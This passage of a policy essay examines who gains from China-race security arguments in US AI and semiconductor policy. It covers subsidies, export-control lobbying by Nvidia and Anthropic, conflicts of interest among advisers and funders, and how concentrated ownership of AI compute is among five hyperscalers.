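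The same events also support the opposite view, since both governments used their chokepoints before they backed down. Dependence restrains a government only if the government expects to lose more than it gains by acting, and leaders often accept large economic losses for territory or security. The silicon shield has the same weakness. Mutual dependence probably makes small disputes less likely to last, but it is a poor reason to leave Taiwan as the only source of the chips that matter most.

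### Who gains from the security arguments?

Companies have used competition with China to ask for many different things. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to the military and won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration saying America "Must Win the AI War". OpenAI has argued that rules on copyrighted material would damage American prospects against China, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar language in the major companies' submissions to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

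Some critics say the race is largely an invention. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concludes that American actors created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar view, that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States. These critics overlap, since Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. They have to explain China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that plan shows that Beijing wants a strong AI industry, not that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

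A company can profit from a claim that is true, so it is more useful to ask who gains and who pays for each policy:

| Policy | Security argument | Main winners | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory grants and tax credits | Chips if Taiwan stops | TSMC, Intel, Micron, Samsung | Taxpayers |
| Tariff exemption for data centres | A faster AI expansion | Hyperscalers | The US Treasury, up to $36 billion in half a year |
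| Fast permits | A faster AI expansion | Data-centre developers | Neighbours, if they get more pollution or higher bills |
| Chip export controls | Slower Chinese AI | American AI developers, and Huawei in China | Nvidia and its Chinese customers |
| Lighter AI rules | Keeping ahead of China | AI developers | Anyone an unsafe system harms |
| "Sovereign AI" purchases | Independence from foreign providers | Nvidia and cloud companies | The governments that buy |

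In the debate over export controls, companies' arguments closely match their commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells to Chinese customers, argued that American sales would weaken Huawei. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that the same sales would help China catch up. Both present their position as good for national security, and they can't both be right. Each of Anthropic's three requests in *2028* would also help its business. Fewer chips for China would weaken its competitors, a ban on distillation would protect its models from copying, and government support for American AI exports would bring it customers.

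Anthropic's defenders can point out that it gave up sales to Chinese-controlled businesses. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that it had stopped serving such businesses anywhere in the world, and that no other leading developer had done so. This is better evidence of sincerity than a policy paper, but sincere people can overestimate a threat, so it doesn't settle whether the policies are wise.

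Independent advice is hard to find. Ding writes that many people with the expertise to criticise Anthropic's paper work for the company or hope to, including former Biden officials who shaped AI policy. Chhabra was one of Biden's technology advisers. Transformer reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and funded CSET and RAND, which helped to shape the Biden administration's thinking about China. The article discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder. Transformer's criticism is somewhat more credible because it goes against its funder's connections.

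Ownership matters because most policies that expand American compute benefit the same few companies. Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Google's share alone at roughly a quarter. Competition officials measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. If Google has 25% and the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the total is about 1,150 before counting other companies, and higher if the four shares are unequal. American officials call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and a monopoly, such as ASML's on EUV machines, scores the maximum of 10,000.

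Ownership of compute is therefore much less concentrated than chip production. A customer that one cloud company turns away can usually try another. But all five companies are American, so if Washington gives them the same order, they may act as a single supplier to a foreign government. Smaller AI developers face a different problem, because they often rent compute from companies that sell competing models.

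Supporters are right that only companies this large could have built so much so quickly over the past few years, but that doesn't mean the companies need public help. Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose subsidies for such a lucrative industry, although they share Anthropic's fear of authoritarian AI.

Attaching conditions to subsidies is the practical way to make a company's security claim serve the public. A firm that gets money for a factory should have to build it. The CHIPS Act applied this principle by paying grants in stages, but the Trump administration largely gave it up for Intel when it converted the company's grants into a government shareholding.
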